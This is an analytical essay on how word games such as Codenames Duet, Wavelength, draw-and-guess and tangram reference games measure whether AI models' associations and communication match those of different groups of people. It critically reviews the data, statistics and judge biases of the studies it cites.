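Claims about alignment are mostly about people, who don't all connect words in the same way. A British clue-giver might say "car" for BOOT, but an American guesser would probably pick another word, because Americans call that part of a car the trunk. How well an AI does with human partners therefore depends on who the partners are.

The most detailed data on this come from Codenames Duet, the two-player version, which has no rival team. The players share a board of 25 words, but each has a separate key to the words that the other must find, and they take turns giving clues. In *Modeling Cross-Cultural Pragmatic Inference with Codenames Duet*, Shaikh, Ziems and colleagues (2023) recorded 794 games with 7,703 turns by 153 players, published as the Cultural Codes dataset. The players won only 199 games.

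### What a player's background predicts

Shaikh and colleagues recruited the players on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The players answered questions about their age, country, education and religion, and filled in short questionnaires on personality, moral values and politics. During the game, clue-givers wrote down which targets they meant and why the clue fitted, and guessers explained their guesses. Unlike an ordinary game log, the data therefore record both what the clue-giver meant and what the guesser understood.

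The boards used only 100 of the game's 400 words, the most abstract of the nouns with several meanings. This makes differences between players easier to find, but probably also makes them look larger than they would with the full deck.

Shaikh and colleagues then split each turn into separate decisions and trained small language models to predict them. A model predicting a clue, for example, received the intended targets and the words to avoid, while one predicting a guess received the clue and the words still on the board. One version of each model received only this information, and others also received facts about both players, such as "age: 22". If the extra facts improve the predictions, they carry some information about how people play.

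| What the model predicts | Without background | Best result with background | Most helpful background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets the clue-giver picks | 32.6 | 34.6 | Moral and political views |
| The clue | 23.9 | 26.5 | Moral and political views |
| The clue-giver's explanation | 69.2 | 70.4 | Full demographic survey |
| Words the guesser picks | 65.0 | 67.3 | Age, country, native language |
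| The guesser's explanation | 54.7 | 58.1 | Moral and political views |
| Whether the guess is right | 57 | 67 | Personality |

The first five rows measure how much the predicted words overlap with the real ones, and 100 is a perfect match. The last row is an F1 score, where random guessing scores 50.

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that background plays "a vital role" in players' decisions. That seems too strong for gains that are mostly two or three points. The table also makes the method look more effective than it may be, because it shows the best of five sets of background facts for each task, and some of the others made predictions worse. The test covered only about a tenth of the clue-givers, roughly 15 people, so a few unusual players could have produced gains of this size. The models were tiny even for 2023, though, and a better model might get more out of the same facts.

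The ten-point gain in the last row is harder to attribute to chance, but it has another possible explanation. Ten answers about personality are almost enough to identify one person among 153. Shaikh and colleagues kept each clue-giver's turns in a single part of the data, but they don't describe doing the same for guessers. The model may have partly learned which individuals guess well, rather than how people with a certain personality understand clues.

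Shaikh and colleagues also read 100 clues that a model had generated with background information. In 43 cases the information had made no difference, and in 37 of those both players were white or from North America. The researchers suspect that the model ignores facts that most of its examples share. This is hard to confirm, because *Modeling Cross-Cultural Pragmatic Inference with Codenames Duet* also reports that 124 of the 153 players were from the United States, so most clues would come from such pairs anyway. In another 33 cases the model's clue was more specific or more general than the player's, such as "supernatural" instead of "monster". In 21 of these, the two players differed in race or country. This is better evidence that the model had trouble when players had less in common, though the numbers are small and the researchers sorted the clues by hand.

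### One clue with two readings

Shaikh and colleagues illustrate a misunderstanding with a hypothetical turn. The clue-giver says "slip", meaning FALL and DROP, but the guesser thinks of a slip of paper and picks RECEIPT and CHECK (RECEIPT wasn't among the 100 words). *Communicate to Play* (White, Pandey and Pan, 2024) has an example closer to the data. It used the recorded games to build simulated players from different groups. A simulated clue-giver trained on people with graduate degrees gave the clue "chemical" for COMPOUND. A simulated guesser trained on people with a high-school education or an associate's degree picked POISON, which lost the game at once.

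Both readings are reasonable, and two simulated graduates would probably have had no trouble with this turn. One pair of simulated players doesn't show that people without a degree read "chemical" this way.

Most of the simulated players are GloVe agents with an extra layer of adjustable numbers that transforms each word's vector. During training, White and colleagues adjusted the layer so that each clue moved closer to the words people had picked and away from the rest of the board. They also had Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, play both roles. Four measures compare the simulated players with the real ones, in percent:

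| Measure | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2, 13B | GloVe, untrained | GloVe, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clue accuracy: share of the human clue-giver's clues that the simulated one also gave | 8.8 | 6.8 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Giver target accuracy: share of the human clue-giver's targets that the simulated one also chose | 24.2 | 27.2 | 26.9 | 27.3 |
| Guess accuracy: share of the human guesser's picks that the simulated one also made | 22.5 | 13.7 | 42.2 | 57.0 |
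| Guesser target accuracy: share of the human clue-giver's targets that the simulated guesser found | 13.0 | 11.4 | 38.0 | 53.3 |

Guess accuracy and guesser target accuracy measure different things. When a human guesser misunderstands a clue, a simulated guesser that makes the same mistake does well on guess accuracy, while one that finds the right word does well on guesser target accuracy. For a claim about matching a particular group of people, guess accuracy is the relevant one. (The last row also deserves less weight, because an appendix in White and colleagues puts the human guessers' own target accuracy at 2.7%, which can hardly be right for people who won a quarter of their games.)

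The trained guesser matched more than half of the human's picks, which is decent for a board with up to 25 words. The clue-givers are much weaker stand-ins for people. A "graduate clue-giver" that gives the same clue as a real player 2% of the time isn't a close model of graduates, although a different clue isn't necessarily a bad one.

White and colleagues tested whether groups differ by comparing guessers trained on a group's own games with guessers trained on other people's. Training on the group's own games gave better predictions in 11 of 15 comparisons. The largest gap was for people with graduate degrees, at 59.9% against 50.7%. For both age groups, training on the other group's games worked slightly better.

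These comparisons rest on few guesses. The published percentages imply that the test contained 519 guesses, 142 of them from people with graduate degrees, so the largest gap is 13 guesses. It is also the largest of 15 gaps, some of which would be sizeable by chance alone. Education may well affect how people read clues, but these comparisons are weak evidence of how much.

### Reasoning about the partner's group

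White and colleagues' main proposal is a clue-giver that works out which group its partner resembles. It contains several guesser models, each trained on a different group. For each possible clue, it computes

score = ln *P*(target | clue) − cost

where *P* is the chance that the chosen guesser model picks the target. The cost is the chance of the likeliest losing word plus a tenth of the chance of the likeliest neutral word.

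Suppose, using invented numbers and leaving out neutral words, that for "chemical" the graduate model gives COMPOUND a 30% chance and POISON 15%, while the high-school model gives them 12% and 35%. For "mixture", both models give COMPOUND 25% and POISON 5%. With a graduate partner, "chemical" scores −1.35 and "mixture" −1.44, so the agent says "chemical". With a high-school partner, "chemical" scores −2.47 and "mixture" still scores −1.44, so the agent says "mixture".

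The agent doesn't know its partner's education, so it keeps a weight for each group. After every guess it updates the weight:

new weight = *β* × old weight + (1 − *β*) × *P*(guess | clue, group)

where *β* sets how slowly the weight changes. If the partner answers "chemical" with POISON, the high-school weight ends up higher than the graduate one, assuming they started out equal. Bills and colleagues' Bayesian clue-giver did something similar, but its hypotheses were sets of word vectors rather than groups of people.

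The method improved play between simulated partners. In 1,000 games with the high-school guesser, it won more often than clue-givers that used only one fixed model of the guesser, either the graduate or the bachelor's one. It also did best in 100 games with Llama 2 as the guesser. White and colleagues show the win rates only as bars in a chart, so it's hard to say how large the gains were.

The first result also doesn't fit the cultural explanation very well. The clue-giver with the highest win rate contained models of people with bachelor's and graduate degrees but no model of the high-school group, so it can't have won by recognising its partner's group. Switching between two imperfect models apparently worked better than using either one alone, which is useful for an agent but is weak evidence about culture. No people played in these games, so we don't know whether the method would help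 a real person with a high-school education.

### Word associations without a board

Free-association tests show more directly whose associations a model has. People see a word and respond with the first word that comes to mind. In *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) took 490 English words from a large public collection with answers from about 100 people per word. They asked three open models for associations 100 times per word and varied the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random when raised.

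They counted the distinct answers to each word and measured how typical the answers were of people. To measure an answer's typicality, they took its popularity among people and calculated how many standard deviations it was above the average for all the distinct answers people gave to that word.

| Who answered | Temperature | Distinct answers per word | Average typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 people | – | 38.4 | 1.67 |
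| Mistral 7B | 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 6.8 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

Raising Mistral's temperature made its answers almost as varied as people's, but much less typical. Qwen's answers were more typical than people's and hardly varied at any temperature. Rodriguez and colleagues compare Qwen to a single "prototypical" person and suggest that larger models behave more like this, but the three models come from three companies and differ in more than size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. They also report that two earlier studies, by Abramski and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues, found less varied answers from models than from people. Those studies included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. All these models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the exact numbers may be different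 for newer models.

High typicality can make an AI look closer to people than people are to each other. For "beach", 47% of people said "sand", and Qwen said it all 100 times, so Qwen matches a randomly chosen person 47% of the time. The chance that two random people match is the sum of the squared shares of all the answers, which is less than the largest share unless all the answers are equally common. Qwen would therefore beat the average person on a count of matches, even though it never gave any of the answers that the other 53% gave.

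This doesn't mean that Qwen would fail the 53% in Codenames. Someone who first thinks of "waves" can still pick BEACH when the clue is "sand". A player that always gives the most common association may even be a good partner for strangers. The narrow range matters more when a model stands in for a whole population, as a model judge does. (Models' guesses in Wavelength also vary less than people's.)

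The most common answer also depends on the population. *The truth is no diaper* (Vintar and Javoršek, 2025) compared three models with Slovene speakers on 40 emotional words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers overlapped most with people's, at 23.3%, followed by Llama 3.3 at 18.3%. GaMS-9B came last at 14.2% despite extra training on Slovene, but it was probably also the smallest of the three. These overlaps are better than they look, because two sets of human answers typically overlap by no more than 40%.

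Some of the human answers depended on experiences that Slovenes are more likely to share. One person answered "shot" with "Sarajevo", probably because of the city's siege in the 1990s. The models mostly gave near-synonyms and rarely opposites. Their answers to negative words were also more negative than people's, averaging 0.25 to 0.29 against 0.37 on a scale where 0 is extremely negative and 0.5 is neutral. Vintar and Javoršek consider 40 words too few to generalise from.

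Judges may still take a model's associations for a person's. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) included word association among six tasks on which AI systems tried to pass as human. It collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI agents, and ran 72,191 tests with human and AI judges. The preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), concludes from the tasks as a whole that current systems are getting close to impersonating people convincingly. For word games, though, passing as human is a weak standard. A person could easily answer "beach" with either "sand" or "waves". A judge who can't tell which answer came from a machine has learned that some person might have given it, but not whether the machine would understand the person it is playing with.

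### Which people the claim is about

A description of a score should therefore say which people the AI is aligned with, for example "English-speaking online workers, mostly American", rather than just "people". This applies Messick's point about validity to the choice of partners.

An average over players can also hide a poor fit to some of them. Suppose an AI's clues succeed 65% of the time with Americans and 35% of the time with everyone else. With the mix of players in Cultural Codes, where 81% were American, it would average about 59%, the same as an AI that succeeded 59% of the time with both groups. If a new version did two percentage points better with Americans and eight worse with the others, the average would still go up slightly.

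One reply, which I think is mostly right, is that this is a reason to use word games, because they can measure the difference that an average hides.

 

Researchers would have to sample players for this purpose, whereas Shaikh and colleagues' website paired whoever was online. A better design would recruit similar numbers from each group and send every clue, whether from a person or an AI, to guessers in all the groups. If Indian guessers find fewer of an AI's targets than American guessers do, the AI's associations may match theirs less well, or they may be less used to the game. Clues from Indian clue-givers would help separate these explanations, because inexperience wouldn't explain why Indian guessers did well with those clues and badly with the AI's.

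To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in successful guesses from 60% to 50%, such a study would need nearly 400 guesses from each group. In practice it would need more, because guesses by the same player resemble one another. Cultural Codes has only 12 players from India and eight from Brazil.

Even a good sample would describe only groups, and people within a group differ. White and colleagues warn that relying heavily on demographics can lead to stereotyped associations. An AI that gave simpler clues to partners who had left school at 18 might raise that group's average success while misjudging many individuals. Researchers should therefore also report how much success varies among players in each group.

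## How models and 708 people guess points on a scale in Wavelength

Wavelength's numerical guesses show small differences in how people read a clue, which can go unnoticed in Codenames when players pick the same word. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used these guesses in *On the Same Wavelength?* to compare 13 language models with 708 people. They also gave the same clues to human guessers and to model judges, and whether people's or a model's clues came out better depended on which group was used.

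### How the test works

The test, WavelengthEval, has 100 problems. Qiu and colleagues took 50 pairs of opposites from the game's published list of more than 200 and gave each pair two targets. The targets are multiples of 5, spread fairly evenly from 0 to 100. The participants, all adults living in the United States and fluent in English, were paid to take part online.

In one problem, the scale runs from hot (0) to cold (100) and the target is 70. Clues couldn't contain numbers, words from the scale or modifiers such as "slightly", so "slightly cold" was not allowed. Five participants each wrote a clue and the researchers added one, giving six candidates: "coatless", "iced coffee", "refrigerator", "temperature", "Colorado mountains" and "early winter". Fifteen people then guessed the target from each clue. The researchers kept "early winter", because its guesses were closest to 70 on average,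 and collected 25 more guesses for it. The mean of all 40 guesses was 76.3.

Every human clue in the finished test is therefore the best of six, and human guessers picked it. A typical human clue would do worse. ("Temperature" says almost nothing about where to point on a scale of temperature.)

The models received the scale and the chosen clue when guessing, and the scale and the target when giving clues. They answered either directly or after reasoning step by step. They ranged from small open models to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were strong in early 2025 but are well behind the best models of late 2026.

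### Players who anticipate each other

Qiu and colleagues also tried to improve the models' play with the rational speech act model, which starts with an imaginary guesser who takes every clue literally. A clue-giver anticipates that guesser, and a second guesser anticipates the clue-giver (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021, *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*).

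Suppose the target can only be 50, 70 or 90, each equally likely, and the clue-giver has only two clues to choose from. "Early winter" can literally describe weather at any of the three points, since early winter days range from mild to freezing, while "blizzard" fits only 90.

The literal guesser follows the rule

*L*₀(*s* | *u*) ∝ ⟦*u*⟧(*s*) × *P*(*s*)

where *s* is a target, *u* is a clue and *P*(*s*) is how likely the target was beforehand. The term ⟦*u*⟧(*s*) is 1 if the clue is true of the target and 0 if it isn't, and ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. "Early winter" leaves all three targets equally likely, while "blizzard" leaves only 90.

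The clue-giver prefers clues that would lead the literal guesser to the target:

*S*₁(*u* | *s*) ∝ exp(*α* × [ln *L*₀(*s* | *u*) − *C*(*u*)])

*C*(*u*) is the penalty for using a clue, based on its length, for example, and *α* sets how strongly the clue-giver favors the best clue. If all clues have the same penalty and *α* is 1, the probability of giving a clue is proportional to the literal guesser's chance of getting the target from it. For a target of 90, that chance is 1 with "blizzard" and 1/3 with "early winter", so the clue-giver says "blizzard" three times out of four. For 50 and 70, only "early winter" is possible.

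The second guesser works backwards from the clue-giver's habits:

*L*₁(*s* | *u*) ∝ *S*₁(*u* | *s*) × *P*(*s*)

| | Target 50 | Target 70 | Target 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal guesser's belief after "early winter" | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Clue-giver's chance of saying "early winter" | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Second guesser's belief after "early winter" | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |

The chance that the target is 90 drops from 33% to 11%, because a clue-giver with that target would probably have said "blizzard". The average guess falls from 70 to about 63. With *α* at 2, the clue-giver chooses the best clue more consistently, and the chance of 90 falls to about 5%.

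The model takes it for granted that the clue-giver wants to be understood, so it can't be used to find out whether that is true. (In a variant with an opposing team, from *Beneath the Surface* (2026), the clue-giver wants its own team to guess closer than the opponents do.)

In real Wavelength, nobody can list every possible clue or write down which points on the scale each one is true of. Qiu and colleagues therefore had a language model propose other clues the clue-giver might have used, and they used the model's own guesses in place of the literal guesser's.

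### Good averages and narrow guesses

The best models guessed nearly as well as people. Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, missed the target by 9.85 points on average when it reasoned before guessing, compared with 8.98 for people. The best model in each family typically made guesses that correlated above 0.9 with the mean human guesses.

The human figure, however, is the error of a group's mean guess, which was 6.3 for "early winter". If half the guessers had said 40 and the other half 100, that error would have been 0, although everyone had missed by 30. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in a mean, so individuals usually miss by more than their group does. A typical person may well guess worse than Qwen3 32B on these problems, but the published averages aren't enough to tell.

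A model can also reach a correlation above 0.9 while making sizable errors, because the targets cover the whole scale. If the targets are evenly spread, the human means would have a standard deviation of about 30 points. If a model's guesses differed from those means by a random error with a standard deviation of 12 points, the correlation would be about 0.93. A guesser can come close to that correlation by telling hot things from cold and mild from extreme.

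The models did worse at matching the spread of human guesses. Qiu and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance, which is easiest to picture as the work of reshaping one pile of sand into another. On a scale from 0 to 100, it is

*W* = ∫ |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)| d*x*

where *F*(*x*) is the share of human guesses at or below *x* and *G*(*x*) is the model's share. Suppose that five people guess 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and a model guesses 70 every time. The means are identical. To turn the model's guesses into the human ones, we would have to move a fifth of them by 20 points, another fifth by 10, leave a fifth in place, and do the same on the other side. The average move is 12 points, so *W* is 12.

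That is close to what Qwen3 32B scored. These results are for models that reasoned step by step and also used the speech act calculation:

| Model | Average error | Wasserstein distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.63 | 21.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.89 | 12.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.51 | 13.11 |
| Qwen3 32B | 10.05 | 12.02 |

Gemma 3 27B was more accurate than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, but its guesses were no closer to the human distribution. The distances in the second column are partly noise, since even two groups of people would not give identical sets of guesses. If individual guesses had a standard deviation of 18 points, samples of 40 and 32 people from the same population would typically be about 5 points apart, well below the distances for the larger models.

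Entropy is better evidence than distance that the models' guesses are too narrow. It is higher when guesses are spread over more values, and the models' entropy was generally lower than people's. The distance alone doesn't show narrowness, because it would also be 12 if everyone guessed 70 and the model always guessed 82.

The model's guesses may be bunched simply because they come from one model answering the same question many times, while the human guesses come from 40 people. If one person could answer the "early winter" problem 32 times without remembering earlier answers, those answers would probably be bunched too. As with Qwen's word associations, the narrow range matters more when a model stands in for a population than when it is a single partner. It also matters when a model gives clues and has to judge how risky they are. A clue that everyone puts between 65 and 75 is safer than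 one that people put anywhere from 40 to 100. WavelengthEval asked models for their best guess, not for the range of guesses people would make, so its results don't show whether models can judge this risk.

The speech act calculation hardly improved the guesses of models that had already reasoned step by step. Qiu and colleagues suspect this is because the guesses were narrow. If a model puts nearly all its probability on 75, comparing the clue with alternatives can hardly change the guess. Giving a model better or worse alternatives from a different model also made little difference. The other possible reason is that models already do something similar when they reason. In its written reasoning about "soup" on a scale from snack to meal, Qwen3 32B compared a small can eaten on the go with a bowl served with salad and bread before guessing 60.

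### The judge prefers the clues it helped to choose

The calculation helped much more with giving clues. Qwen3 32B first proposed 32 clues for each target, then chose among them according to

*S*₁(*u* | *s*) ∝ *S*₀(*u* | *s*) × *L*₀(*s* | *u*)

Here *S*₀ is how likely the model was to produce the clue, and *L*₀ is how likely the model, as a guesser, is to recover the target from it. Andreas and Klein (2016) used an early version of the same idea in *Reasoning About Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, where one network proposed descriptions and another checked whether a guesser would pick the right item from them.

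Qwen3 32B judged the clues in most experiments. This is cheap, but the model might favour its own clues. Because of this possible bias, Qiu and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B and human guessers judge the clues from Qwen3 32B and from people. The table gives the average error in points, so lower is better.

| Who guessed | Direct | Direct + speech act | Reasoning | Reasoning + speech act | Human clues |
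|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 14.39 | 7.66 | 12.25 | 6.79 | 9.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.18 | 9.87 | 12.74 | 8.62 | 8.54 |
| People | 15.48 | 11.92 | 14.23 | 11.61 | 8.98 |

The model's best method beat people by about three points when Qwen3 32B was the judge, but people beat the model by about two and a half points when humans guessed. The first row alone would therefore be misleading about which clues work better for people, who are the intended audience.

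The likely reason is that Qwen3 32B chose clues by how well it could guess from them and then judged those same clues, though it reasoned before judging and not before choosing. Among 32 candidates, some will look good only because of a quirk in how the model places clues on the scale, and this selection favours them. For a target of 60 between short and long, both speech act methods chose "novella". Five people placed it at 49 on average, while guesses for the human clue, "Hollywood movie", averaged 59.

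The human clues had a similar advantage, though, because human guessers had picked each of them from six. Each set of clues did best with the kind of guesser that had selected it. Llama 3.3 70B was not used in either selection, and it guessed about equally well from both sets. So the last row doesn't fairly compare a typical person with the model. Qiu and colleagues had 15 human guesses for each of the six original clues, and the average error over all six would better measure how well people typically give clues.

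Noise may also explain part of the human lead. Only about five people guessed from each of the model's clues, and *On the Same Wavelength?* doesn't say clearly whether the 8.98 for human clues was calculated from five guesses per clue or from all 40. If it was 40, the model's clues were at a disadvantage. With a standard deviation of 18 points between guessers, a clue whose true error is 8 would have an average measured error of about 9.4 with five guesses, but almost exactly 8 with 40.

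Even so, the model judge was not a reliable substitute for people. The clues were the same in every row, yet replacing the guesser reversed the ranking. The judge also overstated the improvement. When the model reasoned first, adding the speech act calculation cut the error by 5.46 points with Qwen3 32B guessing, but by only 2.62 with people guessing. Qiu and colleagues found that choosing from 32 candidates worked better than choosing from 10, but they tested this only with Qwen3 32B as the judge. A longer list contains more good clues, but also more clues that suit that model's quirks.

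All three judges, however, ranked the model's four methods in the same order, with direct answers worst and reasoning plus the speech act calculation best. A model judge may therefore be good enough for choosing between versions of one system, at least when the differences are this large. Researchers still need human guessers to compare a model with people or to find out how well people would understand it. Qiu and colleagues paid only about $150 for the human guesses on the model's clues.

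Using a judge from a different company, such as Llama here, removes the most obvious bias, but the judge may still share associations with the model it is judging. Potter and colleagues found that similar models interpret each other's hints better, and this applies to judges too.

### Nine models that draw for each other

A September 2026 test of much newer models has the same weakness. Huxiu's *我们做了个“你画我猜Benchmark”* (2026) ("We made a draw-and-guess benchmark") describes a game in which nine models each drew 150 Chinese words and phrases, and all nine tried to guess what every drawing showed. The models drew by writing code, but the guessers saw only the finished pictures, which couldn't contain text. No person made any of the 1,350 drawings or 11,961 guesses.

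Each ranked model's score was the average of how often the other ranked models recognised its drawings and how often it recognised theirs. GPT-6 Astra came first with 75.5, ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash with 74.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.3, but their margins of error overlap. The test's strengths are that guesses at a model's own drawings didn't count towards its score, 30 of the words were secret, and a program checked the answers against a list fixed in advance.

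Leaving out a model's guesses at its own work was sensible. The top three models recognised their own drawings about 83% of the time, but models aren't always best at guessing their own work. MiniMax-M3 recognised only 53.3% of its drawings, while the other models' rate on those drawings was 13 percentage points higher.

Huxiu treats a correct guess as proof that the drawing was clear, but it shows only that the drawing was clear to another model. This difference matters most for the ten phrases that reverse a familiar situation. No ranked model scored above 34 on these phrases, although all of them scored at least 70 on ordinary words. For "a cat scoops litter for a person", all 56 guesses that counted for the eight ranked models were wrong. Some of the drawings showed the cat holding the shovel and the person crouching by the litter box, but the guessers still answered with a Chinese nickname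 for cat owners, roughly "litter-scooping officer".

Perhaps a person would have seen the joke at once. If so, the drawings were fine and the guessers failed, but a wrong guess counts against both sides. Correct guesses are just as hard to interpret. Six of the eight ranked models drew loneliness as one person on a bench at night, and five of those six included a street lamp. All seven other ranked models recognised Qwen3.8-Max's version. People might recognise it too, or the models might share a stock image that means loneliness mainly to them. A few hundred human guesses would help show which is true.

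### What the choice of scales leaves out

Qiu and colleagues picked their 50 pairs by hand as "comparatively more commonsensical and less subjective". This suits their purpose, which was to test whether models can work out what a clue-giver means. If people disagree strongly about the subject itself, a guess far from the target is weak evidence about that skill. In Messick's terms, such disagreement would be an irrelevant influence on the score.

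If the claim is about alignment with people's values, the same disagreement would be much of what we want to measure. A model that correlates above 0.9 with the average American on hot and cold or snack and meal may do much worse on the scales that Qiu and colleagues left out. A few of the remaining pairs do involve values, such as vice and virtue, or useless and useful university majors. If the clue on the last of these is "philosophy", and half the guessers say 20 while the other half say 80, a model that guesses 50 matches the mean but is 30 points away from every guesser. With more scales like that, the gap between the models' narrow guesses and the human spread would probably be larger, and the mean would be a worse summary of what people think.

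Qiu and colleagues don't present their results as evidence about values, and it would be a mistake to cite the correlation that way. The participants' location also limits the claim, since even "early winter" presumably suggests colder weather in Minnesota than in Florida, and it might seem an odd clue to people in Singapore.

The test also reduces the game to one clue and one guess. In the commercial game, teammates argue about where to set the dial, and the clue-giver learns from their mistakes over many rounds. If a partner has just put "early winter" at 90, a good clue-giver will choose something warmer the next time the target is 70. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their version leaves out this learning. WavelengthEval can therefore support claims about shared-meaning alignment with American adults on fairly uncontroversial scales, but it cannot measure collaborative alignment.

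### When better answers are less human

Within each model family in WavelengthEval, larger models were more accurate and guessed more like people. In Wavelength, accuracy and similarity to people will usually keep improving together, because the right answer depends on what people mean by a clue. But on questions that people systematically get wrong, a model becomes less like them as it becomes more accurate.

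Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, found signs of this in a task where human opinion can differ from the truth. They used 121 two-player games on a grid, most of them new variants of tic-tac-toe. More than 450 people judged the games before playing them, and about 20 people answered each question about each game. One question was how the game would end if both players played "reasonably". The researchers used the answers to compute an expected result, from −1 if the first player is certain to lose to 1 if certain to win. They could also compute or estimate the result under perfect play for 78 of the games.

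Fit here is *R*², the share of the variation in one set of judgments that another set accounts for. OpenAI's later GPT-5 fit perfect play better than its o3 did (0.82 against 0.71), but fit people's judgments less well. People's own fit to perfect play was 0.62, so a model that gets close enough to perfect play must differ from people. In one game on a 3 × 3 board, the second player may place two pieces on the first turn. People thought this was a slight disadvantage for the first player (−0.15). GPT-5 rated it −0.58, and −1 when allowed to reason for longer.

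This compares only two models from one company on one kind of game, so it doesn't establish a general pattern. When people and models rated how much fun the games would be, newer models were not consistently closer to people or further from them. The models that answered without reasoning first also judged who would win more like each other than like people, which is another reason not to treat agreement between model judges as agreement with people.

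It also matters whether GPT-5 was unable to give a novice's answer or just gave a better one. When Collins and colleagues replaced "reasonably" with "optimally" in the question, o3 moved further from people and came about as close to perfect play as GPT-5. They infer that o3 adjusts its answers to the kind of player, while GPT-5 struggles to produce human-like mistakes. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because asking about reasonable play isn't the same as asking what a beginner would say. A model might be able to give both answers but give the correct one by default. The beginner's answer is more useful to a good clue-giver. For example, on a scale from dangerous to safe, "flying" is a good clue for a point near the safe end only if the guesser knows the accident statistics or isn't afraid of planes.

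## How partners settle on names in repeated picture-matching games

Reference games that repeat the same pictures can show whether partners adapt to each other. In 1964, the psychologists Krauss and Weinheimer found that people use shorter and shorter phrases for a figure they refer to repeatedly, but only if the listener can answer. In *Referring as a collaborative process* (1986), Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explained why the listener matters. AI researchers still use versions of their experiment.

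### From a long description to "the ice skater"

Eight pairs of students sat on opposite sides of a screen. Each student had cards with the same 12 tangrams, abstract figures made of seven simple shapes. The clue-giver had to get the guesser to lay out the cards in a particular order, and both could talk as much as they liked. They played six rounds, with a new order each time.

In the first round, one clue-giver described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the third round the description was "the person ice skating, with two arms", and from the fourth round on it was "the ice skater". On average, clue-givers used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. Pairs put only 2% of the cards in the wrong place.

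By the sixth round, the name for a figure no longer seemed to depend much on the other cards on the table. If people chose words only to distinguish a figure from the others, descriptions would get shorter within each round as fewer cards remained. In the first round, they shortened by 4.6 words with each card, but by the sixth the drop was only 0.4 words per card, partly because there was less left to cut.

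Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that both players are responsible for each description. The clue-giver proposes one, and the guesser accepts it, asks about it or suggests something else. They move on once both believe the guesser has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. In *Grounding in communication* (1991), Clark and Brennan call this process grounding. In one of their examples, a man refers to his feet as "my dogs", and he and his listener have to reach the mutual belief that he means his feet. That belief then becomes part of their *common ground*, the information they believe they share, so he can rely on it the next time he says "my dogs".

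In 1996 Brennan and Clark introduced the term *conceptual pact* for a temporary agreement between partners to see something in a certain way, such as treating a tangram as an ice skater. Some researchers call the resulting short name a convention. Others reserve that word for meanings that a whole community shares, so the same result may count as a convention in one paper and a pact in another.

### What a new partner reveals

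A name can get shorter without any pact between the partners. The clue-giver may have had practice, or "the ice skater" may be a name that anyone would understand. Changing the guesser helps separate these explanations, because the clue-giver still has the practice, but a pact with the old partner doesn't help the new one.

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, had 32 clue-givers play six rounds with one guesser and then six with another. What the second guesser did during the first game varied:

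| Second guesser during the first game | Words per figure, last round with first guesser | Words per figure, first round with second guesser |
|---|---|---|
| Sat beside the clue-giver, silent | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| Saw and heard everything by video | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| Heard the talk but couldn't see the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 |
| Was in another room, doing something else | 8.2 | 30.4 |

The clue-givers in the last row started at 40.7 words per figure with their first partner. By the sixth round they used 32.5 fewer, but about two-thirds of that reduction disappeared when a newcomer replaced that partner. The rest of the reduction probably came from practice, since the clue-givers no longer had to invent a way of seeing each figure.

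The grammar changed too. In the last round with the first guesser, 83% of these clue-givers' opening descriptions took a form like "the stair climber" or "stair climber", which implies that the name is already known. With the newcomer, only 10% did. When the new guesser had sat beside the clue-giver, the share stayed above 80% and was 100% for the first figure, before the guesser had shown any sign of understanding. So the clue-givers were adapting to what they thought each partner knew, not just reacting to failures.

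An AI that forms pacts should therefore shorten its descriptions with a familiar partner and lengthen them again for a stranger. The 2026 experiments with AI mostly test whether it shortens them.

### People, models and mixed pairs

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies and mixed pairs. Each pair described ten tangrams in each of five rounds and swapped roles after every figure. The guesser couldn't reply in words, but both players saw which figure the guesser picked and whether it was right. The researchers didn't tell people whether their partner was human. GPT-5 and the other models in these experiments can interpret images, but they are well behind the best models of late 2026.

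| Pair | Accuracy | Words per description |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% in round 1, 93% in round 5 | 20 in round 1, 6 in round 5 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% in round 1, 99% by round 4 | 58 in round 1, 56 in round 5 |
| One person and GPT-5 | 54% in round 1, about 70% in round 5 | About 30 in round 5 |

The GPT-5 pairs ended up more accurate than people. Unlike the GloVe agents in Codenames, they did not start out in agreement, so they must have learned during the game, but they did so without shortening their descriptions. A model can reread its whole input, so when its partner repeats nearly the same 56 words, it can look up which figure they referred to last time. This works well between two models, but few people would want to communicate this way.

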